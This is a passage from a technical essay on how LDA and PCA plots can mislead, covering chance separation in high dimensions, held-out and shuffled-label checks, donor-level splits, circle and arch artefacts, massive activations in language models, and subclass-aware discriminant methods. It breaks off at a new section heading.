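Researchers who study the shapes of bones and faces have argued over the same problem in between-group PCA, which runs PCA on the class means alone and resembles LDA without the rescaling by $S_W$. Farnell (2022), in *An Exploration of Pathologies of Multilevel Principal Components Analysis*, generated 300 variables of pure noise for three groups. The groups looked clearly different when they were small, but overlapped heavily at 300 points each. When he kept one group at 10 points and increased the other two to 300, the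 small group remained an outlier. For unequal groups the formula becomes $\sqrt{d(1/n_1+1/n_2)}$, which for 300 variables gives 5.6 standard deviations between a group of 10 and a group of 300. The smallest class on a plot is therefore the most likely to look separate by chance.

As a rule of thumb, Farnell suggests having at least as many points in each group as there are variables. This seems lenient for round noise, because the formula still gives a gap of 1.4 standard deviations with that many points.

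Mitteroecker and Schaefer (2022), in *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics*, used three-dimensional face scans of 100 male and 100 female adolescents, with 250 landmark points per face. They split the females arbitrarily into two groups of 50. An accurate plot should show some difference between males and females but none between the two female groups.

On the first two principal components of all the scans, the female groups overlapped completely. Between-group PCA pulled them slightly apart. LDA on the first four principal components gave a similar amount of overlap, but LDA on the first 100 completely separated males from females and put a large gap between the two female groups. There were still twice as many scans (200) as dimensions (100), so $S_W$ was invertible and no software would have reported a problem.

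Averaging the inverse of $S_W$ over random samples, as in the earlier calculation, and applying it to two random groups of 50 gives an expected gap of about 0.4 standard deviations with four components and 2.9 with 100. Mitteroecker and Schaefer also drew the changes in face shape that correspond to the axes. They consider the drawings for 100 components uninterpretable because these show noise that happens to separate the groups. The weights of an LDA axis can therefore mislead in the same way as the plot.

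### Few photographs per person

Besides exaggerating separation, LDA can fail to find the best axis when there are few training examples. Martinez and Kak (2001), in *PCA versus LDA*, challenged the general belief that LDA is better than PCA for recognising objects in images. They compared the two methods on photographs of 50 people, with only two training photographs of each person, and repeated the comparison for 21 different choices of training photographs. They found that PCA can outperform LDA with so few photographs and that its results depend less on which photographs are in the training set, but LDA did better with large training sets.

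With two photographs of each of 50 people, LDA estimates $S_W$ from only 50 differences, one per person, so the rank of $S_W$ is at most 50 however many pixels the photographs have. If both photographs of a person have the same lighting, that pair adds no lighting variation to $S_W$. PCA is more stable because it estimates $S_T$ from all 100 photographs and never divides by a small variance.

These results are consistent with Belhumeur and colleagues' experiments, whose first training set was also small but had six photographs per person under varied lighting. LDA needs training data whose within-class variation resembles that of the data it will later be applied to, and a small, well-designed training set can provide this.

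### Fitting fewer numbers

One remedy is to run PCA first and apply LDA to the leading components, as Belhumeur and colleagues did with faces. PCA ignores the labels, so it cannot favour directions that happen to separate the classes. With 100 points, reducing 4,096 dimensions to 10 gives ten points per dimension, and the apparent gap for random labels falls to about 0.7. Mitteroecker and Schaefer recommend using five to ten times as many cases as variables for LDA.

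However, PCA may discard the direction that separates the classes, like the fifteenth component in Chang's example. In the datasets Mitteroecker and Schaefer analysed, separation increased until they had included roughly 5 to 15 components, levelled off, then increased again as noise accumulated. They suggest using cross-validated accuracy to choose the number of components. Choosing the number that gives the clearest training plot would bring back the false separation.

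Many studies instead choose the number of components by explained variance. *A Middle Pleistocene Denisovan molar from the Annamite Chain of northern Laos* compares a fossil tooth with three groups of ancient and modern humans. It applied LDA to the components that held about 90% of the variance, 18 for one set of shape measurements and 24 for another. A 90% rule ignores how many teeth there are, so it doesn't prevent false separation on its own. The researchers also checked that the groups were already visible under PCA, cross-validated the LDA, and added the Laos molar only after fitting the axes.

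Shrinkage, also called regularisation, keeps all the dimensions but replaces $S_W$ with $S_W+\lambda I$. Adding the positive number $\lambda$ to every variance gives the matrix an inverse and prevents LDA from dividing by a variance near zero. As $\lambda$ grows, the LDA axis turns towards the difference between the class means.

In the running example, where $S_W$ is known exactly, shrinkage can only make classification worse. With $\lambda=1$ the weights become $2/10$ and $2/1.25$, which lowers $d'$ from 4.06 to 3.60 and raises the error from 2.1% to 3.6%. With $\lambda=10$ the error is 18%. On real data, shrinkage also makes the estimate of $S_W$ more stable, and held-out accuracy is again the natural way to choose $\lambda$ given this trade-off. Kim and colleagues even describe models with far more dimensions than points in which a negative $\lambda$, combined with a projection onto a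 few directions, classifies best.

Shrinkage also can't make a training plot trustworthy. Even with a very large $\lambda$, LDA still uses the difference between the class means. If the data has equal variance in every direction of a 4,096-dimensional space, two random groups of 50 points each still appear 12.8 standard deviations apart.

Sparse LDA forces most of the weights to zero. Lu and Qiao explain that such methods assume only a few variables account for the difference between the classes. If so, the axis can be accurate even with many more dimensions than points. If the difference is spread thinly over many variables, Wang and Jiang expect at least one well-known version to do poorly. Rotating the data can turn a few large differences into many small ones, so sparse LDA, unlike ordinary LDA, depends on the choice of coordinates.

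### Held-out points and shuffled labels

The most direct check is to leave some points out, fit the axes to the rest, and draw both sets on the same plot. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the training points would form two clouds 12.8 standard deviations apart, and the held-out points of both groups would form a single cloud in the middle. Liu, Anirudh and colleagues (2019), in *Function Preserving Projection for Scalable Exploration of High-Dimensional Data*, recommend this check for their supervised projection, which searches for two linear axes that reveal a pattern in a chosen label or measurement. If the pattern is real, the training and held-out plots should look alike.

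Holding out points leaves fewer for fitting, which hurts most when data is scarce. Cross-validation avoids some of this by holding out each point in turn. But each fit produces slightly different axes, possibly mirrored, so the software has to align them before it can combine the held-out points in one plot. Reporting the cross-validated error next to an ordinary plot is simpler.

Every step that learns from data must be fitted without the held-out points. The pipeline in *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* has several such steps. Before classifying cells, it ranks genes by between-class variance relative to within-class variance, keeps about 20,000, standardises them and runs PCA. The ranking uses the cell labels, so applying it to all the cells would let the test labels influence the axes. The pipeline avoids this by fitting every step on the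 training cells and applying the result to the test cells.

A different kind of control is to shuffle the labels at random, refit the projection and record how well it separates the shuffled classes, repeating this many times. The share of shuffles that do at least as well as the real labels is a p-value, which estimates how often chance alone would produce such a result. Liu and colleagues used 300 shuffles on a synthetic dataset, and none matched the real pattern. They report a p-value of 0.0, but 300 shuffles can only show that it is below roughly 0.003.

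Liu and colleagues also fitted their method to random data of many sizes. They needed about ten times as many samples as dimensions for a moderately strong pattern to count as significant. This ratio is close to Mitteroecker and Schaefer's recommendation, but it may not apply to LDA because Liu and colleagues used a curved function to predict a numerical quantity.

The choice of score matters for a shuffling test. When there are more dimensions than points, LDA can project each class onto a single point whether the labels are real or shuffled, so $d'$ on the training points is always infinite. Held-out accuracy still distinguishes real labels from shuffled ones. A low p-value also shows only that some difference exists, and with enough data even a tiny difference is significant. *Morphological Divergence Without Genetic Differentiation in Widely Distributed Chinese Cipangopaludina Species*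 therefore had good reason to use two checks on its 62 snail shells in four groups. It used permutation tests for the differences between groups and leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one shell at a time, for the accuracy of LDA.

### Points that share a source

Random splits and shuffles assume that the points are independent. Cells from the same donor, tokens from the same document and photographs from the same camera session are not. If a random split puts cells from the same donor on both sides, LDA can learn donor-specific differences, and the classes will seem to be separate in the held-out cells too.

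Suppose two classes have no real difference, and each contains 1,000 cells from each of five donors, measured in 200 dimensions. Individual cells vary with a variance of 1 in every dimension, and each donor shifts all of their own cells by a random amount with a variance of 0.1. If the 5,000 cells per class were independent, the mean difference would show a gap of only 0.3 standard deviations. But each class mean averages just five donor shifts, so the squared length of the mean difference is about

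$$2\times200\times\left(\frac{0.1}{5}+\frac{1}{5{,}000}\right)=8.1 ,$$

and the apparent gap is about 2.7 standard deviations. Held-out cells from the same ten donors show nearly the same gap. Cells from new donors show none on average.

A shuffling test fails here too if it shuffles the labels of individual cells, because that spreads each donor's cells evenly across the classes and makes the gaps between the shuffled classes far too small. The test has to shuffle whole donors. With five donors per class, there are only 126 ways to divide the ten donors into two groups of five, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.008, even with millions of cells.

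*Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* uses both kinds of split. In the LDA plots mentioned earlier, axes fitted on one group of donors still separate six types of spleen cell in another group. This is good evidence that the axes reflect cell type rather than the peculiarities of particular donors, although the comparison is visual and has no error rate. The main benchmark on human cell types instead splits each tissue's cells at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. Its accuracy figures measure how well the method labels new cells from donors in the training data, and accuracy on new donors could be lower.

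Splitting by source excludes more data than any of the other checks, because leaving out one donor removes all of that donor's cells. It also requires a record of where each point came from. Without that record, nobody can tell from the plot whether LDA has separated the classes or the sources.

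## What can a PCA plot show that is not in the data?

A PCA plot can show circles and arches that the data barely follows. With too few points, PC1 can be mostly noise, and in a language model's representations a few extreme tokens can account for most of the variance. Because PCA never uses the labels, it can't exaggerate the gap between labelled groups the way LDA does.

### Circles from nearly perpendicular vectors

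Six unit vectors can be arranged in a ring so that each has a dot product of 0.1 with its two neighbours and 0 with the other three. Neighbours are then at 84 degrees, and all other pairs are at 90 degrees. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their dot product, so neighbours are 1.34 apart and other pairs are 1.41 apart. The six points are almost equally far from one another, and nothing in these distances suggests a circle.

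The singular value decomposition gives their positions on a PCA plot. Its matrix $U$ contains the eigenvectors of the table of dot products between points:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.1&0&0&0&0.1\\0.1&1&0.1&0&0&0\\0&0.1&1&0.1&0&0\\0&0&0.1&1&0.1&0\\0&0&0&0.1&1&0.1\\0.1&0&0&0&0.1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiply $G$ by the vector (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5), which contains the cosines of 0°, 60°, 120° and so on. The first entry becomes 1 + 0.1(0.5 + 0.5) = 1.1 and the second becomes 0.5 + 0.1(1 − 0.5) = 0.55. Every entry grows by the same factor of 1.1, so this wave is an eigenvector. The same holds for any wave that fits the ring, because

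$$\cos(\theta(j-1))+\cos(\theta(j+1))=2\cos\theta\,\cos(\theta j),$$

so a wave that advances by an angle $\theta$ from one point to the next has the eigenvalue $1+0.2\cos\theta$.

| Wave around the ring | Angle per step | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0° | 1.2 |
| One cycle (cosine and sine) | 60° | 1.1, twice |
| Two cycles (cosine and sine) | 120° | 0.9, twice |
| Alternating signs | 180° | 0.8 |

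Centring removes the constant wave. PC1 and PC2 are then the cosine and sine of a single cycle, and the plot shows a perfect hexagon. Opposite corners are twice as far apart as neighbours on the plot, but only 5% further apart in the data. (If $G$ were instead the covariance matrix of six sensors in a ring, the waves would be the weights of the components.)

Linsefors (2026), in *Almost-orthogonal directions can look circular in PCA plots*, warns researchers who think they have found circular features in neural networks that vectors arbitrarily close to perpendicular can also produce a circle in the plot. If neighbouring dot products are 0.001 instead of 0.1, the eigenvalues after centring are 1.001, 0.999 and 0.998, and the single cycle still comes first. The order of the points around the ring is real, since neighbours are slightly more similar, but the points don't lie close to a flat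 circle. The explained variance helps to reveal this. With dot products of 0.1, the hexagon holds 46% of the variance, but the circle would hold only 2.4% with 100 vectors.

### Arches and waves from smooth change

When the similarity of two points depends only on their distance around a ring, sines and cosines are eigenvectors of the similarity matrix. If similarity falls off gradually with distance, the longest waves have the largest eigenvalues and become the first components. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a similar result for physical systems that look the same from every site of a regular grid.

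Points along a line, such as measurements over time, give nearly the same waves, except that the line has two ends. Let $t$ run from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. PC1 is then roughly $a\cos(\pi t)$, which falls steadily from one end to the other, and PC2 is roughly $b\cos(2\pi t)$, which falls and rises again. Since $\cos2x=2\cos^2x-1$,

$$\text{PC2}=b\left(\frac{2\,\text{PC1}^2}{a^2}-1\right),$$

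which is a parabola. Data that drifts smoothly from one state to another therefore appears as an arch. The start and end have the same position on PC2, even if the data never moved back towards where it began.

A random walk produces this arch although it has no preferred direction. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) analysed a point that takes a random step at each moment. In a space with far more dimensions than steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two positions depends only on the number of steps between them. They proved that the projection of a long walk onto each principal component is a cosine, and that any two of these projections plotted against each other trace a Lissajous curve, the figure drawn by two oscillations at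 right angles.

They also found that component $k$ holds $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance. The random steps contain slow and fast waves in equal amounts, but adding up the steps to get positions multiplies the height of a wave with $k$ half-cycles by about $1/k$, and so its variance by $1/k^2$. PC1 therefore holds 61% of the variance and PC2 15%. A two-dimensional plot of a random walk in thousands of dimensions thus shows 76% of the variance, which would normally look like strong evidence of simple structure. The formula closely matched a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions.

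This matters for plots of neural network training, where each point is the full set of the network's weights at one step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, for 150,000 steps and ran PCA on stretches of 1,500 consecutive steps. To make this feasible, they first reduced the weights to 30,000 dimensions with a random projection. The plots looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that PC1 held more of the variance, as it would if the walk also drifted steadily in one direction. But the network was learning, and its final accuracy on held-out images was 71%. An arch on such a plot is therefore not evidence for or against progress in training.

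*The purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the random walk as the null hypothesis for any ordered data with memory. A commenter argues that arches can still be informative, because if a process develops in stages, the turning point of the arch tends to mark the midpoint of its development, which may be far from the midpoint in time. The arch of a plain random walk turns halfway through the steps, so a turning point elsewhere is worth explaining, though steps that shrink over time can also move it.

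Smooth data can also produce oscillations that nobody would find in the original signals. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), which showed this for the kind of smooth, brief signals common in brain recordings. Small differences in timing are enough. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same single bump $z(t)$, but neuron $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$. Its response is approximately

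$$a_iz(t+\tau_i)\approx a_iz(t)+a_i\tau_iz'(t).$$

The first component is the bump, and the second is its slope $z'(t)$, which is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls. The second component therefore looks like one cycle of an oscillation, although no neuron oscillates.

Geography has the same effect as time. In many species, populations that live close together have similar gene frequencies. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, explain that this similarity creates periodic shapes on maps of the principal components, which researchers can mistake for traces of past migrations.

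Some waves in a PCA plot can reflect real structure in the data. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) studies a network that is trained on the properties of atomic nuclei and learns a vector for each number of protons. The first two components of these vectors separate even numbers from odd ones. This split is unlikely to be a phantom oscillation, because phantoms typically have one frequency per component, with lower frequencies explaining more variance. Alternating between even and odd is the highest possible frequency, so smoothness would put it last, as in the table for the ring.

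The helix of GPT-2's position vectors is harder to judge. Ning and colleagues plotted every pair of the first six components and found a clear pattern in all 15 plots, whereas in LLaMa-7B the pattern disappeared in the later components. They conclude that GPT-2's pattern has many dimensions. But any vectors that change smoothly with position would also produce waves on several components, so these plots alone don't show that GPT-2 computes with a helix.

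### Axes made mostly of noise

Even pure noise has a PC1, because some direction always has the most variance in a finite sample. If $n$ points are drawn from $d$-dimensional noise with a true variance of 1 in every direction, the sample variance along PC1 is about $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. For 400 activations of 4,096 numbers each, $d/n$ is 10.24 and the sample variance along PC1 is about 17.6, although the true variance in that direction is 1.

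Now add extra variance $l$ along one true direction, which statisticians call a spike. For large samples, PC1 points partly along the true direction only if $l>\sqrt g$. Above this threshold, the squared cosine of the angle between PC1 and the true direction is

$$\cos^2\alpha=\frac{1-g/l^2}{1+g/l}.$$

*Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model* (Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone, 2013) gives this result for data with no more dimensions than points, and *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* gives it for any ratio of dimensions to points. The table uses $d=4{,}096$ and $l=5$, so the true variance along the spike is 6.

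| Points | PC1 variance, noise only | PC1 variance with the spike | Squared cosine | Angle to the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.8 | 54.8 | 0 | 90° |
| 400 | 17.6 | 18.3 | 0.19 | 64° |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 0.46 | 47° |
| 4,096 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 0.80 | 27° |
| 40,960 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 0.98 | 9° |

A direction with six times the variance of any other accounts for only 19% of PC1's squared length with 400 points, and none of it with 100. *Inference of principal components of noisy correlation matrices with prior information* (2016) gives the same threshold as a maximum number of dimensions per point, $l^2$, which is 25 in this example.

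The threshold exists because noise can by chance produce a direction with more variance than the spike. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) uses this argument to estimate where PCA fails, and adds that in a finite sample the probability of losing the direction grows gradually, without a sharp cut-off. Collecting more data doesn't guarantee that PCA will recover the direction, because according to *A Guide for Sparse PCA*, PC1 converges to the true direction only if the ratio of dimensions to data points shrinks towards zero.

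Noise can therefore hide classes in a PCA plot. Two equally common round classes with means $\Delta$ standard deviations apart have extra variance $\Delta^2/4$ along the line between the means. With 400 activations of 4,096 numbers each, $\Delta$ has to exceed about 3.6 before PC1 starts to align with that line. Classes 3 standard deviations apart would leave almost no trace on the plot, although the best axis separates them with an error of only 6.7%. These figures are a rough guide, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others.

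### A few tokens that dominate the plot

Suppose one token in 128 has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate where all the others are near zero, and the remaining variation has a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. The rare tokens add a variance of

$$\tfrac{1}{128}\cdot\tfrac{127}{128}\cdot1{,}000^2\approx7{,}750,$$

so PC1 holds 65% of the total. At a value of 3,000 it would hold 94%. The plot then shows nearly all the tokens in one dense spot and a few far away, and PC1 only distinguishes the extreme tokens from the rest.

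Language models contain such extreme tokens. Researchers call their huge values massive activations and link them to attention sinks, which are tokens that draw attention from many others, often regardless of the input. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the middle layers of ten language models. Even after they centred the activations, PC1's share of the variance ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Centring doesn't help because it subtracts the same vector from every token, which leaves the extreme tokens just as far from the others.

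PC1's share depends heavily on which tokens and layers the plot includes, as Delisle and Tan's other measurements show:

| Model | Change | PC1 share before | PC1 share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Leave out the first token | 97% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Leave out the first token | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Use the last layer instead of a middle one | 93–94% | 11% |
| DINOv2-base (images) | Add spare tokens for the model's internal use | 96% | 4% |

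Leaving out the first token fails for Qwen-2.5-7B, presumably because other tokens also have massive activations. Removing tokens with unusually long activation vectors is more general. Delisle and Tan tried this on Qwen models, with cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. Each cut-off removed only about 0.8% of the tokens in early and middle layers. Judging by the reconstruction errors they report, this lowered PC1's share of the variance from about 99% to about 3%.

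Other measurements are less extreme. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the coordinate with the most variance held about 9% of the total on average, and the top five held about 19%. These figures don't contradict Delisle and Tan's, because PC1 can hold much more variance than any single coordinate. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with huge values in their middle layers, one or two components were enough to reach 50–90% of the variance in those layers, while models like Llama-3-8B required hundreds. The choice of tokens may explain why this seems to conflict with PC1's 97% share in Llama-3.1-8B, which falls to 3% without the first token.

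Standardising each coordinate also stops a single huge one from dominating, but it shrinks the differences between ordinary tokens on that coordinate. In the example with 128 tokens, the huge coordinate has a standard deviation of 88, so those differences shrink by a factor of 88. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* instead clips the five coordinates with the most variance at three standard deviations from their means. This leaves ordinary tokens unchanged but only partly solves the problem, because the extreme tokens inflate the standard deviation that sets the clipping limit. In the example, clipping lowers the value of 1,000 to about 272, and PC1 still holds 12% of the variance.

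Ning and colleagues either leave out the first token or scale every activation to length one. Scaling also stops the later layers, whose activations are longer, from dominating a plot of all layers, but it removes any information in an activation's length. They run PCA without centring to keep the origin in place. PC1 may then simply point towards the mean activation if the mean is long compared with the spread around it.

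High explained variance can be misleading when a few tokens dominate the variance. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation from a small number of learned directions, on Qwen-2.5-7B. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. A PCA plot of the same activations would also show at least 99.9% of the variance but almost nothing about how ordinary tokens differ. A quick remedy is to plot PC2 against PC3, which gives the same picture as subtracting PC1 from the data and rerunning PCA.

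### Checking a PCA plot

You can test whether a component is more than noise by shuffling each column of the data table separately and running PCA again. Shuffling keeps the variance of every coordinate but destroys the covariances. In the example with 400 activations, PC1 of the shuffled data would have a variance of about 17.6, and only a clearly larger value in the real data would count as evidence of structure. SOCR, a statistics teaching resource at the University of Michigan, lists a comparison of this kind, called parallel analysis, as one way to choose the number of components. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning*, which simulates a network of neurons, used 10,000 random permutations to calculate a p-value for the variance each component explained.

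For ordered data, a simulated random walk with the same number of steps is a fairer comparison than shuffled data, because shuffling also destroys the smoothness. PC1 of a random walk holds 61% of the variance, but after shuffling it would hold under 1% in a walk of 1,000 steps through 10,000 dimensions. A shuffling test would therefore indicate overwhelming structure in a walk with no underlying trend. If PC3, PC4 and PC5 are waves of increasing frequency whose shares of the variance fall as $1/k^2$ with component number $k$, a random walk explains the plot as well as anything else does.

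Another check is to fit PCA separately to two random halves of the data and measure the angle between the resulting axes. Two noisy estimates differ more from each other than from the true axis. For the spike with $l=5$, the PC1s of two independent samples of 400 points would be about 79 degrees apart, although each is 64 degrees from the true direction. With 40,960 points in each sample, they would be 12 degrees apart. If two components have similar variances, it is better to compare the plane they span in one half with the plane they span in the other.

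Agreement between halves only rules out sampling noise. A smooth drift produces the same arch in both halves, and massive activations that occur in every document produce the same extreme tokens in both.

Two models can have similar PCA components partly because they processed the same text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ran PCA on several hundred vectors, each representing a role that a language model had played. The components were nearly identical in the chat version of Gemma 2 27B and in the base version, which had no chat training. The researchers suggest that the base model had already learned these axes from its training text. But the base model processed text that the chat model had written, which may explain some of the agreement. Repeating the analysis with text written by the base model would be a stronger test.

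## What happens to structure inside a class?

LDA treats every difference between points of the same class as noise, so distinct groups that share a label can overlap in its projection. PCA keeps such groups apart if they differ along a high-variance direction. Several other linear methods are designed to show both the classes and the groups inside them.

### Two subgroups in each class

So far, each class in the running example has been one long ellipse. Call the class with mean (1,1) A and the other B, and now let each consist of two equal-sized subgroups, centred 2.9 units to the left and right of the class mean. Each subgroup has a horizontal variance of 0.59 and a vertical variance of 0.25, so the horizontal variance of the whole class is still $2.9^2+0.59=9.0$. The class means haven't moved either, so $S_W$, $S_B$, $S_T$ and all the axes stay the same.

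The table compares the separation between classes with the gap between the two subgroups of one class, measured in subgroup standard deviations.

| Axis | Separation of the classes, $d'$ | Gap between subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 0.74 | 7.5 |
| Mean difference | 1.32 | 6.3 |
| PC2 | 2.94 | 1.3 |
| Discriminant axis | 4.06 | 0.3 |

A histogram along the discriminant axis has one peak per class and doesn't show the subgroups. A histogram along PC1 has four peaks, at −3.99, −1.78, 1.78 and 3.99, which belong to classes B, A, B and A in that order. A single cut at zero on PC1 now misclassifies almost half of the points, but three cuts, one between each pair of neighbouring peaks, misclassify only about 8%. PC1 therefore carries much more information about the class than its $d'$ of 0.74 suggests, because $d'$ uses only means and variances.

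Analysts often need to find this kind of structure. Patients with one diagnosis may fall into two subtypes that need different treatment. A class may also contain a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the label in the training data without being part of its meaning, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. If only some images in the class carry the mark, they form a subgroup that an LDA plot may merge with the rest.

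LDA can also hide points that belong to neither class. A point at (20, 1) is 19 units from the mean of class A, but on the discriminant axis it is only one standard deviation away and looks ordinary. If a point from class A is mislabelled B, LDA exposes the mistake when there is plenty of data, because the point lands about four standard deviations from the other points labelled B. With little data, LDA fits the wrong label along with the right ones and hides the mistake. PCA doesn't use labels, so it can't fit a wrong one, which is why it could reveal the kidney patient whose recorded sex was wrong.

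### Changing the weights of pairs

PCA maximises the sum of squared distances between points on the plot, counting every pair equally. Koren and Carmel give each pair a weight $d_{ij}$ and maximise

$$\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}\,\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2 ,$$

where $y_i$ is the position of point $i$ on the plot. If the points have labels, they multiply the weight of every same-class pair by a number $t$ between 0 and 1. Setting $t=1$ gives PCA, and $t=0$ ignores same-class pairs altogether.

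Ignoring them changes less than one might expect. For $C$ equally large classes, the squared differences add up to $n^2S_T$ over all pairs and to $n^2S_W/C$ over same-class pairs, so the axes are the leading eigenvectors of

$$S_T-\frac{1-t}{C}\,S_W .$$

Even $t=0$ removes only half of the within-class covariance if there are two classes, and a tenth of it if there are ten, because the differences between points from different classes also include the spread within each class. In the running example, $d'$ on the first axis rises only from 0.74 to 0.81. The method did better on Koren and Carmel's images of the digits 0, 4 and 6. PCA mostly showed the variety among the 4s, while $t=0$ separated the three digits. But weighting each pair by one over its original distance, without using any labels, gave almost the same plot, which they consider a peculiarity of this dataset.

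Their next version divides the weighted sum by the total variance of the projection and requires the plotted coordinates to be uncorrelated. When the classes are equal in size, this ratio is a constant minus a multiple of the within-class share of the variance. The best axes are therefore the LDA axes for any $t$ below 1, and the subgroups are again no longer visible. Koren and Carmel's plot of ten digits has equal classes, with 39 images of each digit. It separates the digits much better than PCA does, but with only 390 images of 320 pixels each, some of this separation could be due to chance.

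To keep the shape of a class, the weights have to depend on distance. What Koren and Carmel call normalised LDA maximises

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{different class}}\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2/\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert}{\sum_{\text{same class}}\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2/\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert} .$$

Two distant points of the same class now count less in the denominator, so the projection is penalised less for keeping them apart. In a test with one round and one elongated cluster, ordinary LDA found an axis on which both had about the same spread, while normalised LDA found one that showed their different shapes and still separated them.

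The method needs only class labels, but unlike LDA, it depends on the units of the data, because they affect its weights. I also expect it to lose its advantage in hundreds of dimensions, where noise makes most distances nearly equal. The weights then hardly vary, and the method gives nearly the same result as LDA.

### Keeping neighbours together

Sugiyama (2007), in *Dimensionality Reduction of Multimodal Labeled Data by Local Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, also relaxes the demand that a whole class be compact. His method starts from an affinity $A_{ij}$ between two points of the same class, which is close to 1 for neighbours and close to 0 for distant points:

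$$A_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to its seventh-nearest neighbour in the class. Local versions of the two covariance matrices then weight the pairs as follows, up to a common factor:

| Pair | Weight in local $S_W$ | Weight in local $S_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same class $c$ | $A_{ij}/n_c$ | $A_{ij}\,(1/n-1/n_c)$ |
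| Different classes | 0 | $1/n$ |

The method then solves LDA's generalised eigenvalue problem with these matrices in place of $S_B$ and $S_W$. If every affinity is 1, the result is ordinary LDA. Otherwise, the method pulls neighbours of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, without forcing distant members of a class together. It also isn't limited to $C-1$ axes, so it can produce a two-dimensional plot of two classes.

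For the running example, suppose the affinity is exactly 1 within a subgroup and 0 between subgroups. The two axes then have eigenvalues of 20.4 and 6.2. A direction in which all classes and subgroups share the same Gaussian distribution has an eigenvalue of 0.5, however wide the distribution is. If we added a hundred such directions and enough of them were wide, a PCA plot would no longer separate the subgroups, but the local method would still rank the original two axes first.

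The first axis points along (0.83, 0.56). The four subgroups alternate by class on it, as they do on PC1, so this axis alone does not separate the classes. This happens because pairs of points from different classes get full weight, including the part of their distance that comes from the subgroups.

Sugiyama tested the method by merging classes and checking whether it still showed the original ones. In a dataset of five thyroid measurements, he combined patients with overactive and underactive thyroids into one class. Ordinary LDA and the local method both separated the sick from the healthy reasonably well, but only the local method kept the two diseases apart. When he merged the letters A and C into one class against B, LDA separated the B's but mixed the A's with the C's.

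LDA failed more seriously on the iris data when setosa and virginica were merged into one class, mixing that class with versicolor. Versicolor lies between the other two species, so its mean is close to the mean of the merged class. The local method separated all three species. These plots show low-dimensional data, with 4 to 16 measurements per point, and the points plotted are the same ones used to determine the axes.

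The affinities become less reliable in high dimensions because noise can determine which points are neighbours. For data with few labels, *Semi-Supervised Local Fisher Discriminant Analysis for Dimensionality Reduction* (Sugiyama, 2010) proposes a version that also preserves the overall structure of unlabelled points.

### Splitting classes into subclasses

LDA hides only structure that is finer than its labels, so another option is to make the labels finer. Zhu and Martinez (2006), in *Subclass discriminant analysis*, divide each class into clusters and look for axes that separate clusters of different classes. Write $p_{cj}$ for the share of all points that lie in subclass $j$ of class $c$, and $\mu_{cj}$ for its mean. The method maximises $w^\top S_{\text{sub}}w/w^\top S_Tw$, where

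$$S_{\text{sub}}=\sum_{c<k}\sum_{j,h}p_{cj}\,p_{kh}\,(\mu_{cj}-\mu_{kh})(\mu_{cj}-\mu_{kh})^\top .$$

*Speed-up and multi-view extensions to Subclass Discriminant Analysis* (2019) describes the same eigenvalue problem with the two matrices swapped and takes the smallest eigenvalues instead of the largest.

No term compares two subclasses of the same class, so the method does not directly reward pulling them together or pushing them apart. In the running example, the plot is nearly ideal. The first axis is almost vertical and separates the classes with a $d'$ of 3.97, just below LDA's 4.06. The second axis separates the two subgroups of each class by 5.8 standard deviations.

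That result assumes that the clustering has found the right subgroups. *Separability oriented subclass discriminant analysis* proposes handling heavily overlapping subclasses with a hierarchical clustering that favours separable ones. *Adaptive and asymptotic mean-based subclass discriminant analysis* instead learns several means per class along with the projection. A clustering algorithm can also split a class that has no subgroups. Cutting a single Gaussian cloud down the middle gives two halves whose means are 1.6 standard deviations apart, and colouring the halves differently makes them look like two groups. The lack of a gap between them is a sign that the split may be artificial.

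If finer labels already exist, LDA can reveal structure inside a broad class, because that structure then lies between labelled classes rather than inside one. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers in which a single internal feature can respond to unrelated things, such as birds and cars. For the images that activate a feature, the method recorded which of the network's units were on or off, reduced these patterns to one axis with PCA followed by LDA, and fitted clusters along that axis. The labels were individual bird species and car models, and did not indicate which were birds. The method still split every feature shared by birds and cars into a bird part and a car part without error.

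### Subtracting a background dataset

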